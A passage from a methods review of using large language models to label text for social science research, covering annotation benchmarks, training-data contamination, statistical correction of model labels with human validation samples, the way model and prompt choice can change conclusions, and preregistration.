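Haman says the ContentBench results show agreement with a documented procedure and do not prove that models match trained coders. Haman defends the selection of clear posts by arguing that a disagreement is then more likely to come from an error by the tested model. This makes ContentBench more useful for ruling models out than for approving them.

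### The same public tasks, three years apart

The best-known collection of annotation benchmarks comes from Ziems and colleagues, who tested 13 models on 25 English tasks, 20 of which involved classifying or extracting information. They measured agreement between models and human labels on 17 tasks. The best model reached a kappa of 0.40 to 0.65 on eight of these, and agreement was poor on five. Models did best on questions with objective answers and labels with everyday meanings, such as "anger". They did worse on specialist schemes, such as the one for empathy in conversations about mental health.

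No model had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) on every task. GPT-4 scored highest for stance (0.76) but only 0.27 for recognising misinformation, where random answers would score 0.50. FLAN-UL2, a much smaller model, scored 0.77 on misinformation. GPT-4's misinformation score is so far below chance that many of its answers were probably unusable, for example because they gave no permitted label.

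*Evaluating Decision Models* used the same test items in September 2026. The table shows six of its 18 tasks, with the 2023 scores. The trained classifier is RoBERTa, a small language model that Ziems and colleagues trained separately on labelled examples for each task.

| Task | Random answers | GPT-4, 2023 | Trained classifier, 2023 | Range across 19 LLMs, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.79–0.84 |
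| Figurative language | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.66–0.93 |
| Stance | 0.33 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.56–0.76 |
| Political leaning of articles | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.46–0.83 |
| Implicit hate | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.18–0.60 |
| Empathy | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.21–0.31 |

The best 2026 model beat GPT-4's old score on 16 of the 18 tasks, but trained classifiers were still ahead on 9 of the 17 tasks that had a classifier. The 2023 results badly understate how well current models label implicit hate, though concern about how they label empathy is still justified.

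### Do general scores predict annotation quality?

These results also show that a researcher would gain a lot, on average, by choosing a strong recent model over a weak one, but could not tell from reputation or price which of the strong ones to use. Six models came first on at least one of the 18 tasks. Claude Fable 5.1, the most expensive of the 19 to run, did not come first on any. Its median score on the 15 main tasks was 0.65, while Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 0.67 at about a ninth of the cost. Llama 4 Scout, an older and much cheaper model, had a median of 0.49.

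How much the choice of model matters also depends on the task. All 19 models scored within 5 points of each other on misinformation, but the gap was 37 points on the political leaning of articles.

Tichý and colleagues found a similar pattern with 48 models and nine linguistic tasks, though they tested fewer than half of the possible combinations. Qwen3.8-27B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, came within 2.5 points of the best model at identifying parts of speech in old letters. But at deciding whether ambiguous Old English nouns were singular or plural, it got 61% right, while the best model got about 98%. In a test on 115 uses of the word "like" in conversation, the cheaper Gemini 3.5 Flash beat Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. With so few examples, a score near 95% has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small differences between the top models mean little.

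Features of a task may not predict a model's performance either. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* mainly evaluates Jev, a very cheap model that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. None of the task features tested, including the number of labels, their balance and the length of the text, had a significant effect on how far Jev fell behind the best LLM, though with 15 tasks only a strong effect would have shown up. The study also predicted that Jev's stated confidence would be least trustworthy for Indian English dialect, but it was unusually trustworthy there compared with similar tasks. On empathy, Jev gave at least 90% confidence for 78% of the texts and was right about only 38% of those.

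All this evidence is indirect, because it uses price and reputation as substitutes for scores on general benchmarks. Still, it suggests that such scores are useful only for roughly sorting models. Stanford's test on scanned newspapers also supports this, since the most expensive model did much worse than a cheaper one.

### Twenty-seven tasks from non-public data

Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, make the strongest case against relying on published scores. They suspected that earlier studies had overestimated LLMs by testing them on a few popular public datasets, so they used 11 datasets from recent articles in leading journals, all either stored in password-protected archives or obtained directly from the articles' authors. GPT-4's training data might have included some of the tweets or speeches, but it should not have included the labels. The datasets cover 27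 tasks, the same ones used in their 2023 preprint with Fasching.

Experts had labelled the texts for 37% of the tasks, research assistants for 41% and crowd workers for 22%. For each task, Pangakis and Wolken used 250 labelled texts to improve the prompt and another 1,000 to test it. In total, GPT-4 labelled just over 75,000 texts for less than $500.

| | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
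| Accuracy | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Precision | 0.03 | 0.65 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| F1 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.97 |

Precision and recall both exceeded 0.7 on eight tasks, and both fell below 0.5 on three. Scores varied even between tasks on the same dataset. For a dataset of US Congress speeches, the four tasks were to decide whether a speech was about immigration and whether its tone was favourable, hostile or neutral. GPT-4's F1 was 0.81 on one task and 0.26 on another. So even a published validation of the same model on the same speeches could be badly misleading about a different label.

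Differences in label frequency may explain some of this spread, since F1 falls when a label is rare even if the model recognises it just as well. But they can't explain recall as low as 0.25. GPT-4 did well on tasks that resembled summarising, and worse where it had to infer the context of a conversation or distinguish national, racial and religious identities. It also did badly on tasks where human coders often disagreed, but good agreement among coders only weakly predicted a good score.

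Pangakis and Wolken suggest that scores may have been lower than in earlier studies because GPT-4 could not have memorised the labels. They did not run GPT-4 on comparable public tasks, so they can't rule out that the non-public tasks were harder.

Models newer than GPT-4 would probably raise many of the low scores, but they are unlikely to have removed the variation. Nakamura and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.5 against new labels from three students, which no model could have memorised, and agreement still differed a lot between tasks. In the 2026 results on public tasks, the best model on each task scored anywhere from 0.26 to 0.93.

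### Contamination

The film reviews show how contamination works. The dataset has been online for two decades, as one file of positive snippets and one of negative ones. Suppose that a model's training data include both files. When a researcher asks about "light, cute and forgettable", the model may answer "positive" because it has learned that this snippet belongs to the positive file. It would get the point without judging the sentence, and the same skill would be worthless on a new review. (The two models that answered "negative" were evidently not reciting this label.)

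A score can be misleading even if only part of the dataset has leaked. If a model has memorised the labels of 30% of the test items and gets 75% of the rest right, it scores 0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 75% = 82.5%, but it would score 75% on new texts.

Researchers can look for contamination in several ways:

- **Compare older and newer data.** Li and Flanigan, whose 2023 study Pangakis and Wolken summarise, compared models' results on tasks released before and after the models' training data were collected. They concluded that contamination was widespread. A drop on newer data can have other causes, though, such as unfamiliar topics.
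- **Search for a marker.** The makers of a benchmark can hide a unique string of characters in its files, as Baltes and colleagues recommend. If a model can reproduce the string, the files were probably in its training data. If it can't, that proves little.
- **Search the training data.** This is the most direct test, but few developers release their training data. Even for most open-weight models, researchers can download the model but not the texts it learned from.
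- **Change the items.** Researchers can rewrite a text so that its correct label changes, for instance by turning "forgettable" into "unforgettable". A model that keeps giving the old label may be remembering the original. It may also have misread the new version, so one such case is not enough.

Many benchmark makers do none of this. Baltes and colleagues cite a survey of 572 benchmarks for computer code, 82.5% of which did not address contamination. The share may be higher or lower for social science benchmarks.

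Ways of keeping test items out of training data have drawbacks too. Tichý and colleagues keep the input and output files for their nine tasks private, so outsiders have to trust items they cannot check. Newly collected texts work until the next generation of models trains on them. Later models may also learn invented texts like ContentBench's, because Haman has published the data.

Public availability doesn't guarantee a high score. The empathy labels have been public for years, and the best 2026 model still scored below random answers. A public dataset can also overstate a model's performance even when the model hasn't memorised it. Its makers may have dropped the texts that coders disagreed on, or the language may have changed since. Developers also improve their models on the kinds of task that popular benchmarks contain. Chatelain and colleagues note that language-technology researchers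 who study social issues concentrate on a few tasks, including sentiment, hate speech and stance. A model could do well on those and still struggle with a category that a researcher invented for a single study.

### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks can save a lot of work by narrowing the list of models to test. A team that knows its posts are full of sarcasm could use ContentBench to reduce 59 candidates to the four or five that did best, then test only those on posts labelled by paid coders. Tichý and colleagues recommend using their results to choose models to try and to judge whether a project is feasible, but they say researchers must decide for themselves how much accuracy their analysis needs.

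A failure on an easy benchmark is more informative than a success. A model that misses 96% of ContentBench's hard sarcastic posts is very unlikely to find subtler sarcasm in real posts. Researchers should still read some of the wrong answers before rejecting a model. On a task of modernising the spelling of old texts, gpt-oss-120b scored 32% while most models scored above 97%. It had often returned labels such as "no_change" instead of the modernised word, and a clearer instruction might have fixed that.

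Shared tests also make studies comparable. If two papers report different accuracies for two models on two corpora, the difference could come from the models or the corpora. When everyone uses the same items, only the setups differ, which is how *Evaluating Decision Models* could measure progress since 2023. This works less well when scores are close to the maximum. On one of Tichý and colleagues' grammar tasks, the best run differed from the reference labels on only 6 of 318 examples, and the team found that 2 of the reference labels were wrong and 15 were debatable.

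Researchers who want current results can look at several collections. Tichý and colleagues' dhAIBench website and ContentBench both accept contributions, and Haman mentions TextClass, an ongoing ranking of models on social science classification in several languages. BenCSSmark contains 27 French datasets, on subjects such as biased statements in Wikipedia and the difference between hateful and merely critical messages to politicians. All of these depend on volunteers to keep up with new models. ContentBench's published results end in September 2025, and few researchers starting a project now would choose the models it ranked highest.

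### What would a stable open model change?

As Fang and colleagues also warn, a company may change or withdraw the model that a published validation tested. The changes are not always harmful. When Pangakis and Wolken repeated 14 of their tasks after seven months, GPT-4's accuracy had risen by 0.7 percentage points and its F1 by 0.02, but they had to rerun the tests to find this out.

An open-weight model stays the same, so every validation adds to what researchers know about it. But a large number of validations would not be enough by itself. One study alone validated GPT-4 on 27 tasks, and on a third of them either precision or recall was below 0.5, so a researcher could not infer from those results whether GPT-4 would do well on a new task.

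Many validations of closely related tasks would be far more useful. Suppose 30 teams had used the same open model and nearly the same prompt to find moral appeals in English social media posts, and recall had been close to 80% almost every time. The immigration team would then need its own labels mainly to check that its corpus was not an exception. A sample with 30 positive posts could be enough for that check, whereas measuring recall to within 5 points would take 246. The model would find fewer than 18 of the 30 about four times in five if its true recall were 50%, but almost never if it were 80%.

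For this to work, teams would have to publish their failures as well as their successes, or the 30 validations would make the model look more dependable than it was. Researchers would also need somewhere to find the results. Chatelain and colleagues say that social scientists now routinely report how well their models performed, but that nobody has compiled these reports.

Staying with one model would mean forgoing better ones as they appear, though at present the loss may be modest. In the September 2026 tests, the open-weight Gemma 4 31B had a median score of 0.61, against 0.67 for the best model, and cost about a fifteenth as much to run. Many projects could accept that difference in exchange for a well-documented model. Until a model has been documented that well, Abdurahman and colleagues seem right that a citation will rarely be enough.

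## Does a good score protect the study's conclusions?

Suppose the immigration researchers have 10,000 posts by opponents of immigration and 10,000 by supporters, and 20% of the posts on each side appeal to purity. The model finds 90% of these appeals in opponents' posts but only 70% in supporters' posts. On both sides, it wrongly marks 5% of the other posts as appeals to purity.

| | Opponents | Supporters |
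|---|---|---|
| Posts that appeal to purity | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Of these, found by the model | 1,800 | 1,400 |
| False alarms | 400 | 400 |
| Share the model reports | 22% | 18% |
| Accuracy | 94% | 90% |

On a test set drawn from both sides, this model would score well, with 92% accuracy, 80% precision, 80% recall and a kappa of 0.75. Yet its labels show a gap of 4 percentage points where there is none. The standard error of that gap is about 0.6 points, so it would be statistically significant on any ordinary test. Labelling more posts would make the false result more significant.

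The rate a model reports for a group is

reported rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

If recall and the false-alarm rate are the same in both groups, errors shrink a real gap but can't create one. With 80% recall and 5% false alarms in both groups, true rates of 20% and 30% would be measured as 20% and 27.5%. Unequal errors can create a gap, hide it or reverse it. If supporters actually used purity language in 22% of posts and opponents in 20%, the model in the table would still label 19.3% of supporters' posts and 22% of opponents' posts as containing it.

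With 10,000 posts per side, a difference in recall of less than 6 points is enough to produce a significant gap. To detect a difference that small, the researchers would need roughly 400 purity posts from each side, so people would have to label about 2,000 random posts per side.

Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a similar problem in *Benchmark Illusion*, using an invented drug study in which a model reads health records to identify who had a side effect. The drug's true effect was a regression coefficient of 1.0.

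| Errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Mostly misses side effects in patients who took the drug | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Mostly misses them in the comparison group | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labels gave the estimate closest to the truth. Yang and Wang then had eight models relabel the texts of two published studies. In a trial of a reading programme, the effect was 0.44 when humans scored the pupils' essays and between 0.19 and 0.35 when the models did. The model whose scores correlated best with the human ones (0.73) produced only a modest effect. A study of Russian state television had found that news reports credited officials with good economic news more than they blamed them for bad news. Labels from two of the eight models gave the opposite result.

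### Correcting the estimate

Researchers can correct such errors without knowing why the model makes them. They have people label a random subsample of each group and calculate

corrected rate = model's rate in all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the subsample

where each label is 1 for "purity" and 0 for "no purity". With 500 human labels per side, the researchers can expect to find 10 missed posts and 20 false alarms among the opponents. The average difference is −10 / 500, or −2 points, and the corrected rate is 22% − 2 = 20%. Among the supporters they can expect 30 missed posts and 20 false alarms, so the correction is +2 points and the corrected rate is also 20%.

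These counts will vary by chance in a real subsample, so the corrected gap will rarely be exactly zero. Its standard error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 points using only the 500 human labels per side. Without the model, the researchers would need about 910 human labels per side to get a standard error of 1.9 points. The correction is therefore worth making, but its standard error is much larger than the apparent 0.6 points from the uncorrected labels.

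In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this idea for averages, regression coefficients and other quantities. Their confidence intervals are valid however poor the model is, although a better model makes them narrower. Kim's design for LLM judges corrects a pass rate similarly. For averages, *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) gives two conditions: the texts with and without human labels must be random draws from the same population, and the model must be independent of the data used for the estimate. Researchers who revised their prompt on human-labelled posts would break the second condition if they reused those posts for the correction, so they need the untouched test part of the labelled dataset.

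A poor model can make the original method less precise than human labels alone. If the model found 70% of purity posts on both sides and wrongly marked 20% of other posts as purity, the standard error of the gap would be about 3.0 points, compared with 2.5 for human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by weighting the model's labels according to how well they predict the human ones. In the original example, the best weights would reduce the standard error from 1.9 to about 1.7 points.

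Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed a related method for social science, called design-based supervised learning. It replaces each text's label with an adjusted one:

adjusted label = predicted label + (human label − predicted label) / probability of selection

The second term applies only to texts that people labelled. The predicted label can be the model's own, or it can come from a small statistical model that predicts the human label from the LLM's label and other information. In the example, people label one post in 20, so the probability is 0.05. A purity post that the model missed gets an adjusted label of 0 + 1 / 0.05 = 20, and a false alarm gets 1 − 1 / 0.05 = −19. These values are not meaningful for individual posts, but they average out to the right rate. Researchers can use them as the outcome in an ordinary regression.

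The method requires researchers to know each text's probability of selection, which must never be zero. They can therefore oversample likely positives if they record the probabilities, but they can't label only the posts flagged by a word list. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, using uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

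Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If the coders also overlook purity language more often in supporters' posts, the corrected estimate will reproduce their bias.

### Prediction and estimation

*Large Language Models*, an economics working paper (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025), distinguishes two uses of a model that need different safeguards. In a prediction problem, researchers use text to forecast an outcome they can observe separately, such as whether a bill passes or how a share price moves after a headline. In an estimation problem, they use the model to measure a concept in the text and then relate that measurement to something else. Most annotation projects, including the immigration study, are estimation problems.

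When a study uses a language model for prediction, the test material must not have been in the model's training data. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress and asked whether each had passed. Its answers for the House were 91.2% correct, but only 7.4% of the bills had passed, so always answering "no" would have done slightly better. Given only the first half of each description, GPT-4o reproduced the rest word for word for 344 bills, so it had probably memorised them. Telling it to ignore any information from after a bill's introduction reduced that number only to 330. The safest remedy is to use an open model and test it on documents published after its release.

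Estimation requires a validation sample, which is a random sample of texts that people have labelled. Without one, researchers would have to assume that the model reproduces the human measurement on every text, which Ludwig and colleagues consider very hard to defend. Contamination does less harm in estimation. When the validation sample comes from the same corpus, the correction measures the model's average error on that corpus, even if the model has memorised some of the texts.

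To correct a linear regression in which the model labelled the outcome, researchers first run the regression on the model's labels. They then run it again in the validation sample with the model's errors (model label minus human label) as the outcome. Subtracting the second coefficient from the first gives the corrected one. In the two-group example, the first regression gives a gap of 4 points and the second also gives 4 points on average, so the corrected gap averages zero.

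The immigration study is harder to correct because the model also labels the explanatory variable, moral language. Errors in an explanatory variable distort a coefficient in a way that simple subtraction can't correct. The researchers would need a version of these methods designed for such errors, and people would have to label both stance and moral language in the same posts.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the correction on the policy topics of bills, which trained people had already coded. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and ran regressions relating the topics to facts about each bill, such as its sponsor's party. They used many prompts and four models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5-mini. Most of the uncorrected regressions were substantially biased, and their confidence intervals often missed the true value. The corrected regressions were nearly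 unbiased, and their intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. They were also more precise than regressions that used only the 250 human labels. Results were similar with 125 human labels.

These results may be slightly too optimistic, because GPT-4o's training data evidently included some of the bills. A model that is less accurate on a new corpus would save less human labelling.

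Researchers who feel that their concept has no correct label could define it as whatever a particular model returns for a particular prompt, which makes the uncorrected estimate valid by definition. But then they would have to decide whether to redo the study each time a new model came out. Ludwig and colleagues ask what anyone would learn if 60% of the combinations of model and prompt gave a positive relationship and 40% a negative one.

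### How often do model labels change a conclusion?

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues tried to measure how common the problem is. They had 18 models label texts for 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets, using five to seven prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. They counted a conclusion from the model's labels as wrong if only one of the two sets of labels showed a significant difference, or if both did but in opposite directions.

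| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference that the human labels don't show | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that they do show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds a difference in the opposite direction | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is the average of two rates of wrong conclusions, one for cases where the human labels show no difference and one for cases where they show a difference. The other large models in the study also had risks of about 32% to 35%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

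Researchers could nearly always get the result they wanted by choosing a suitable model and prompt. When the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. With only the seven best models, this still happened in 69.7% of cases.

Good scores gave limited protection. On one task, some setups had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. This was a weighted F1, which counts common labels more heavily and can be high even when results on a rare label are poor. Passing the alternative annotator test did not guarantee correct conclusions either, and the risk of wrong conclusions was no lower on tasks where people agreed well.

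Baumann and colleagues also used a regression to test what predicts a wrong conclusion. F1 accounted for 7.7% of the variation the regression explained, and the choice between short and detailed prompts for 0.01%. Whether the test found a significant difference (56.6%) and which task it was (20.8%) accounted for much more. These shares are easy to overinterpret because the whole regression explained only 15% of the variation. It also held F1 constant, so the share for prompts excludes any effect they had by improving F1. Better scores were associated with fewer wrong conclusions on every task, though the relationship was negligible on some.

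Scores on MMLU-Pro, a public test of knowledge and reasoning, were also useful for a rough ranking. Models that scored above 50% had an average risk of about 30%, compared with close to 50% for those that scored below 20%. But models with similar scores are not interchangeable. Yang and Wang found that models scoring above 60% gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the test's questions.

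Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers offering guidance to researchers, and only about four mentioned that wrong labels could lead to false statistical conclusions.

### Why a few human labels prevent false positives

The false positive rate was about 10% with only 100 human labels and no model. It was 30% to 38% when researchers used the model's labels uncorrected, with or without some human labels mixed in. This makes 100 human labels look better than 100,000 from a model, but the comparison covers only false positives.

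If the human labels are correct and the sample is random, a significance test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 5% of the time, whatever the sample size. With fewer labels, the standard error is larger, so a gap must be larger to be significant and the test misses more real differences. The table shows this for true rates of 20% and 30%, with half of the human labels in each group.

| Human labels in total | Standard error of the gap | False positives if there is no gap | Chance of detecting the 10-point gap |
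|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 points | About 5% | 21% |
| 500 | 3.8 points | About 5% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | About 5% | 96% |

With 100 labels, the researchers would miss this large difference about four times in five. But with the 20,000 model labels in the earlier example, the standard error is so small that even a tiny bias in the labels would be statistically significant, and the researchers would mistake it for a finding.

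Corrected estimates behave more like estimates from human labels because their standard errors include uncertainty about the model's mistakes. Baumann and colleagues found that correction reduced false positives, and one version reached the intended 5% rate with only 100 human labels. But correction also raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. This comparison makes correction look somewhat worse than it is, because bias in the uncorrected labels happened to produce some of the effects they detected.

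They also found that 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, less often than any method that used a model. This seems to contradict Ludwig and colleagues, whose corrected estimates were always more precise than human labels alone. The results probably differ because of the quality of the models' labels. Topics of bills are fairly easy to label, while the 37 tasks included some on which F1 was around 0.2. When a model is that poor, its labels add little information, and a correction without a well-chosen weight can add noise. Researchers can use their own validation sample to calculate the standard error with and without the model's labels and see whether the model helps.

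### How far does the 31% apply?

Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, although many tasks had only one label per text. The team dropped texts whose labellers disagreed, which probably made the remaining texts easier than those in a real corpus. It would help to know how often a second team of coders would have changed the conclusions, since some of the 31% may have nothing to do with language models.

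Statistical significance is also a coarse test of whether a conclusion is wrong. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong even though the two estimates may be almost the same. Wrong conclusions were most common near the threshold, where the false-positive rate came close to 70%, but there were many far from it too. The 31% changed little in checks that allowed for uncertainty in the human results. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting texts by a keyword, and researchers might not have chosen to test those.

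The models tested are now old; the best were GPT-4o and open models such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Each could write at most 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Nobody appears to have rerun all 37 tasks with late-2026 models. More recent studies suggest that newer models make some of these errors less often but still disagree enough to change results.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) tested 20 models, up to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on two tasks with known answers, using 11 setups. In one task, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI. The correct answer was always no, because no capable chatbot was publicly available then. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, labelled up to 13% of the reviews as AI-written when given ten per request. The five newest models,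 released in April and May, never labelled more than 2% that way.

There was no such sign of progress on the other task. For each of 100 people, models saw what the person had eaten on two consecutive days and had to choose the day with fewer calories. The second day was correct for about half of the people. GPT 5.5 chose the second day at least 53% of the time in five of its seven usable setups, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in none of its 11. But with only 100 pairs, 53% is weak evidence of bias, because a fair coin lands heads at least 53 times in 100 tosses about 31% of the time.

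Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, had three frontier models use the same rubric to judge how exposed occupations are to AI. Average exposure differed 3.6-fold between models. In a regression on individual workers, the estimated effect varied 2.4-fold depending on which model's scores were used. At county level, it ranged from significantly negative to positive but not significant. This comparison had no human labels, so it can't show which model was closest to the truth, but the measurements differ so much that at most one can be right.

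Newer models could therefore have a lower risk than 31%, perhaps much lower on easy tasks, but no one has measured their risk. Researchers should also avoid changing models partway through a corpus. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) warns that models err in different directions, so a switch could reverse a conclusion even if the analysis stays the same.

### Uncertainty that more texts don't reduce

A standard error normally describes how much an estimate would vary with a different sample of texts. It ignores how much the estimate would vary with an equally reasonable prompt or model. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, proposes estimating both. Leaving out the terms for combinations of factors, the calculation is

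variance of the estimate = variance between texts / number of texts + variance between prompts / number of prompts + variance between models / number of models

Suppose 20% of 10,000 posts appeal to purity, and the estimated share varies between equivalent prompts with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The usual standard error, which ignores this variation, is 0.4 points. With one prompt, the full standard error is √(0.4² + 2²), or just over 2 points, and doubling the number of posts barely changes it. Averaging the results of five prompts reduces the full standard error to about 1 point.

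In Messing's applications to safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. In a set of chatbot comparisons, the problem got worse with more data. The 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt were about right with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 they contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time.

The main source of variation depends on the task. For the safety ratings, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another 5%. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot with several models and prompts to find out which choices matter before labelling the whole corpus.

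The prompts have to be equivalent. On a multiple-choice test, prompt wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance across four suitable versions of the prompt. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off. Including that version and scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompt wording to 70%.

Averaging also can't remove an error that all the setups share. If every model misses more purity language in supporters' posts, the average of 20 models will still show a false gap, with a misleadingly small standard error. Messing acknowledges that this framework measures reliability and that researchers need outside evidence, such as human labels, to check validity. Correcting the estimates with human labels addresses these shared errors. It also makes the choice of prompt matter less, because the corrected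 results from different prompts all estimate the same quantity.

### Preregistering the setup and reporting alternatives

Correction doesn't stop researchers from trying many setups and keeping the one that gives a significant result. Corrected estimates still vary by chance, so picking among them produces extra false positives. Preregistration, a public, dated record of the planned analysis, makes this harder. For the immigration study, the record could look like this:

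| What to fix in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis and estimate | Opponents use purity language in a larger share of posts; corrected difference between the two shares |
| Main setup | A dated model version, the full prompt, the temperature, and the majority label from five runs |
| Unusable answers | Retry three times, then drop the post; abandon the model if more than 5% of posts on either side are lost |
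| Human labels | 500 random posts per side, none of them used to revise the prompt |
| Alternative setups | Two other models and three reworded prompts, all reported |

Preregistration usually works because the data do not exist yet. With a language model, researchers can run the whole analysis privately, find a setup that gives the result they want, and then register it. To prevent this, Thomas and colleagues propose registering the setup and a rule for which future models qualify, then running the analysis on the first qualifying model released afterwards. In their study, the median wait would have been about 10 days.

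They checked how often a setup that produced a false result with one model did so again with the next. The false result did not recur in 17 of 23 cases for the peer reviews and 32 of 44 for the food diaries. They then preregistered their own experiment, in which six of the seven setups that had given a false result with the previous model did not do so with the new one. Real differences that they built into the food data survived the change of model about as often as a repeat with the same model.

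Part of this success probably comes from noise in the food task. A setup that had crossed the 53% line with one model crossed it again with the next in 27% of cases, but about 24% of all usable combinations crossed it too. So most of these "hacks" were probably luck, and almost any fresh test would have exposed them. The method guards against that kind of luck, but not against a bias that the old and new models share. The researchers therefore still need their human labels, and they have to run the new model on the human-labelled posts too.

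Reporting several setups is useful even without preregistration. *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research*, which classified sustainability claims in crowdfunding projects, found that changes to the prompt could significantly affect later analyses, and it provides procedures for checking whether they do. Baumann and colleagues recommend that researchers report every combination of model and prompt they tried, with the effect sizes and p-values from each. In their data, requiring the same result from several independent setups also made deliberate manipulation harder.

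The immigration researchers could show the corrected gap from the main setup first, then the corrected and uncorrected gaps from each alternative. If the uncorrected gaps range from −1 to 4 points while the corrected ones are all close to zero, readers can see that the larger gaps came from the models' errors, not the posts. If the uncorrected gaps are all 4 points and the corrected ones are near zero, the models share a bias that comparing them without the correction would have missed.
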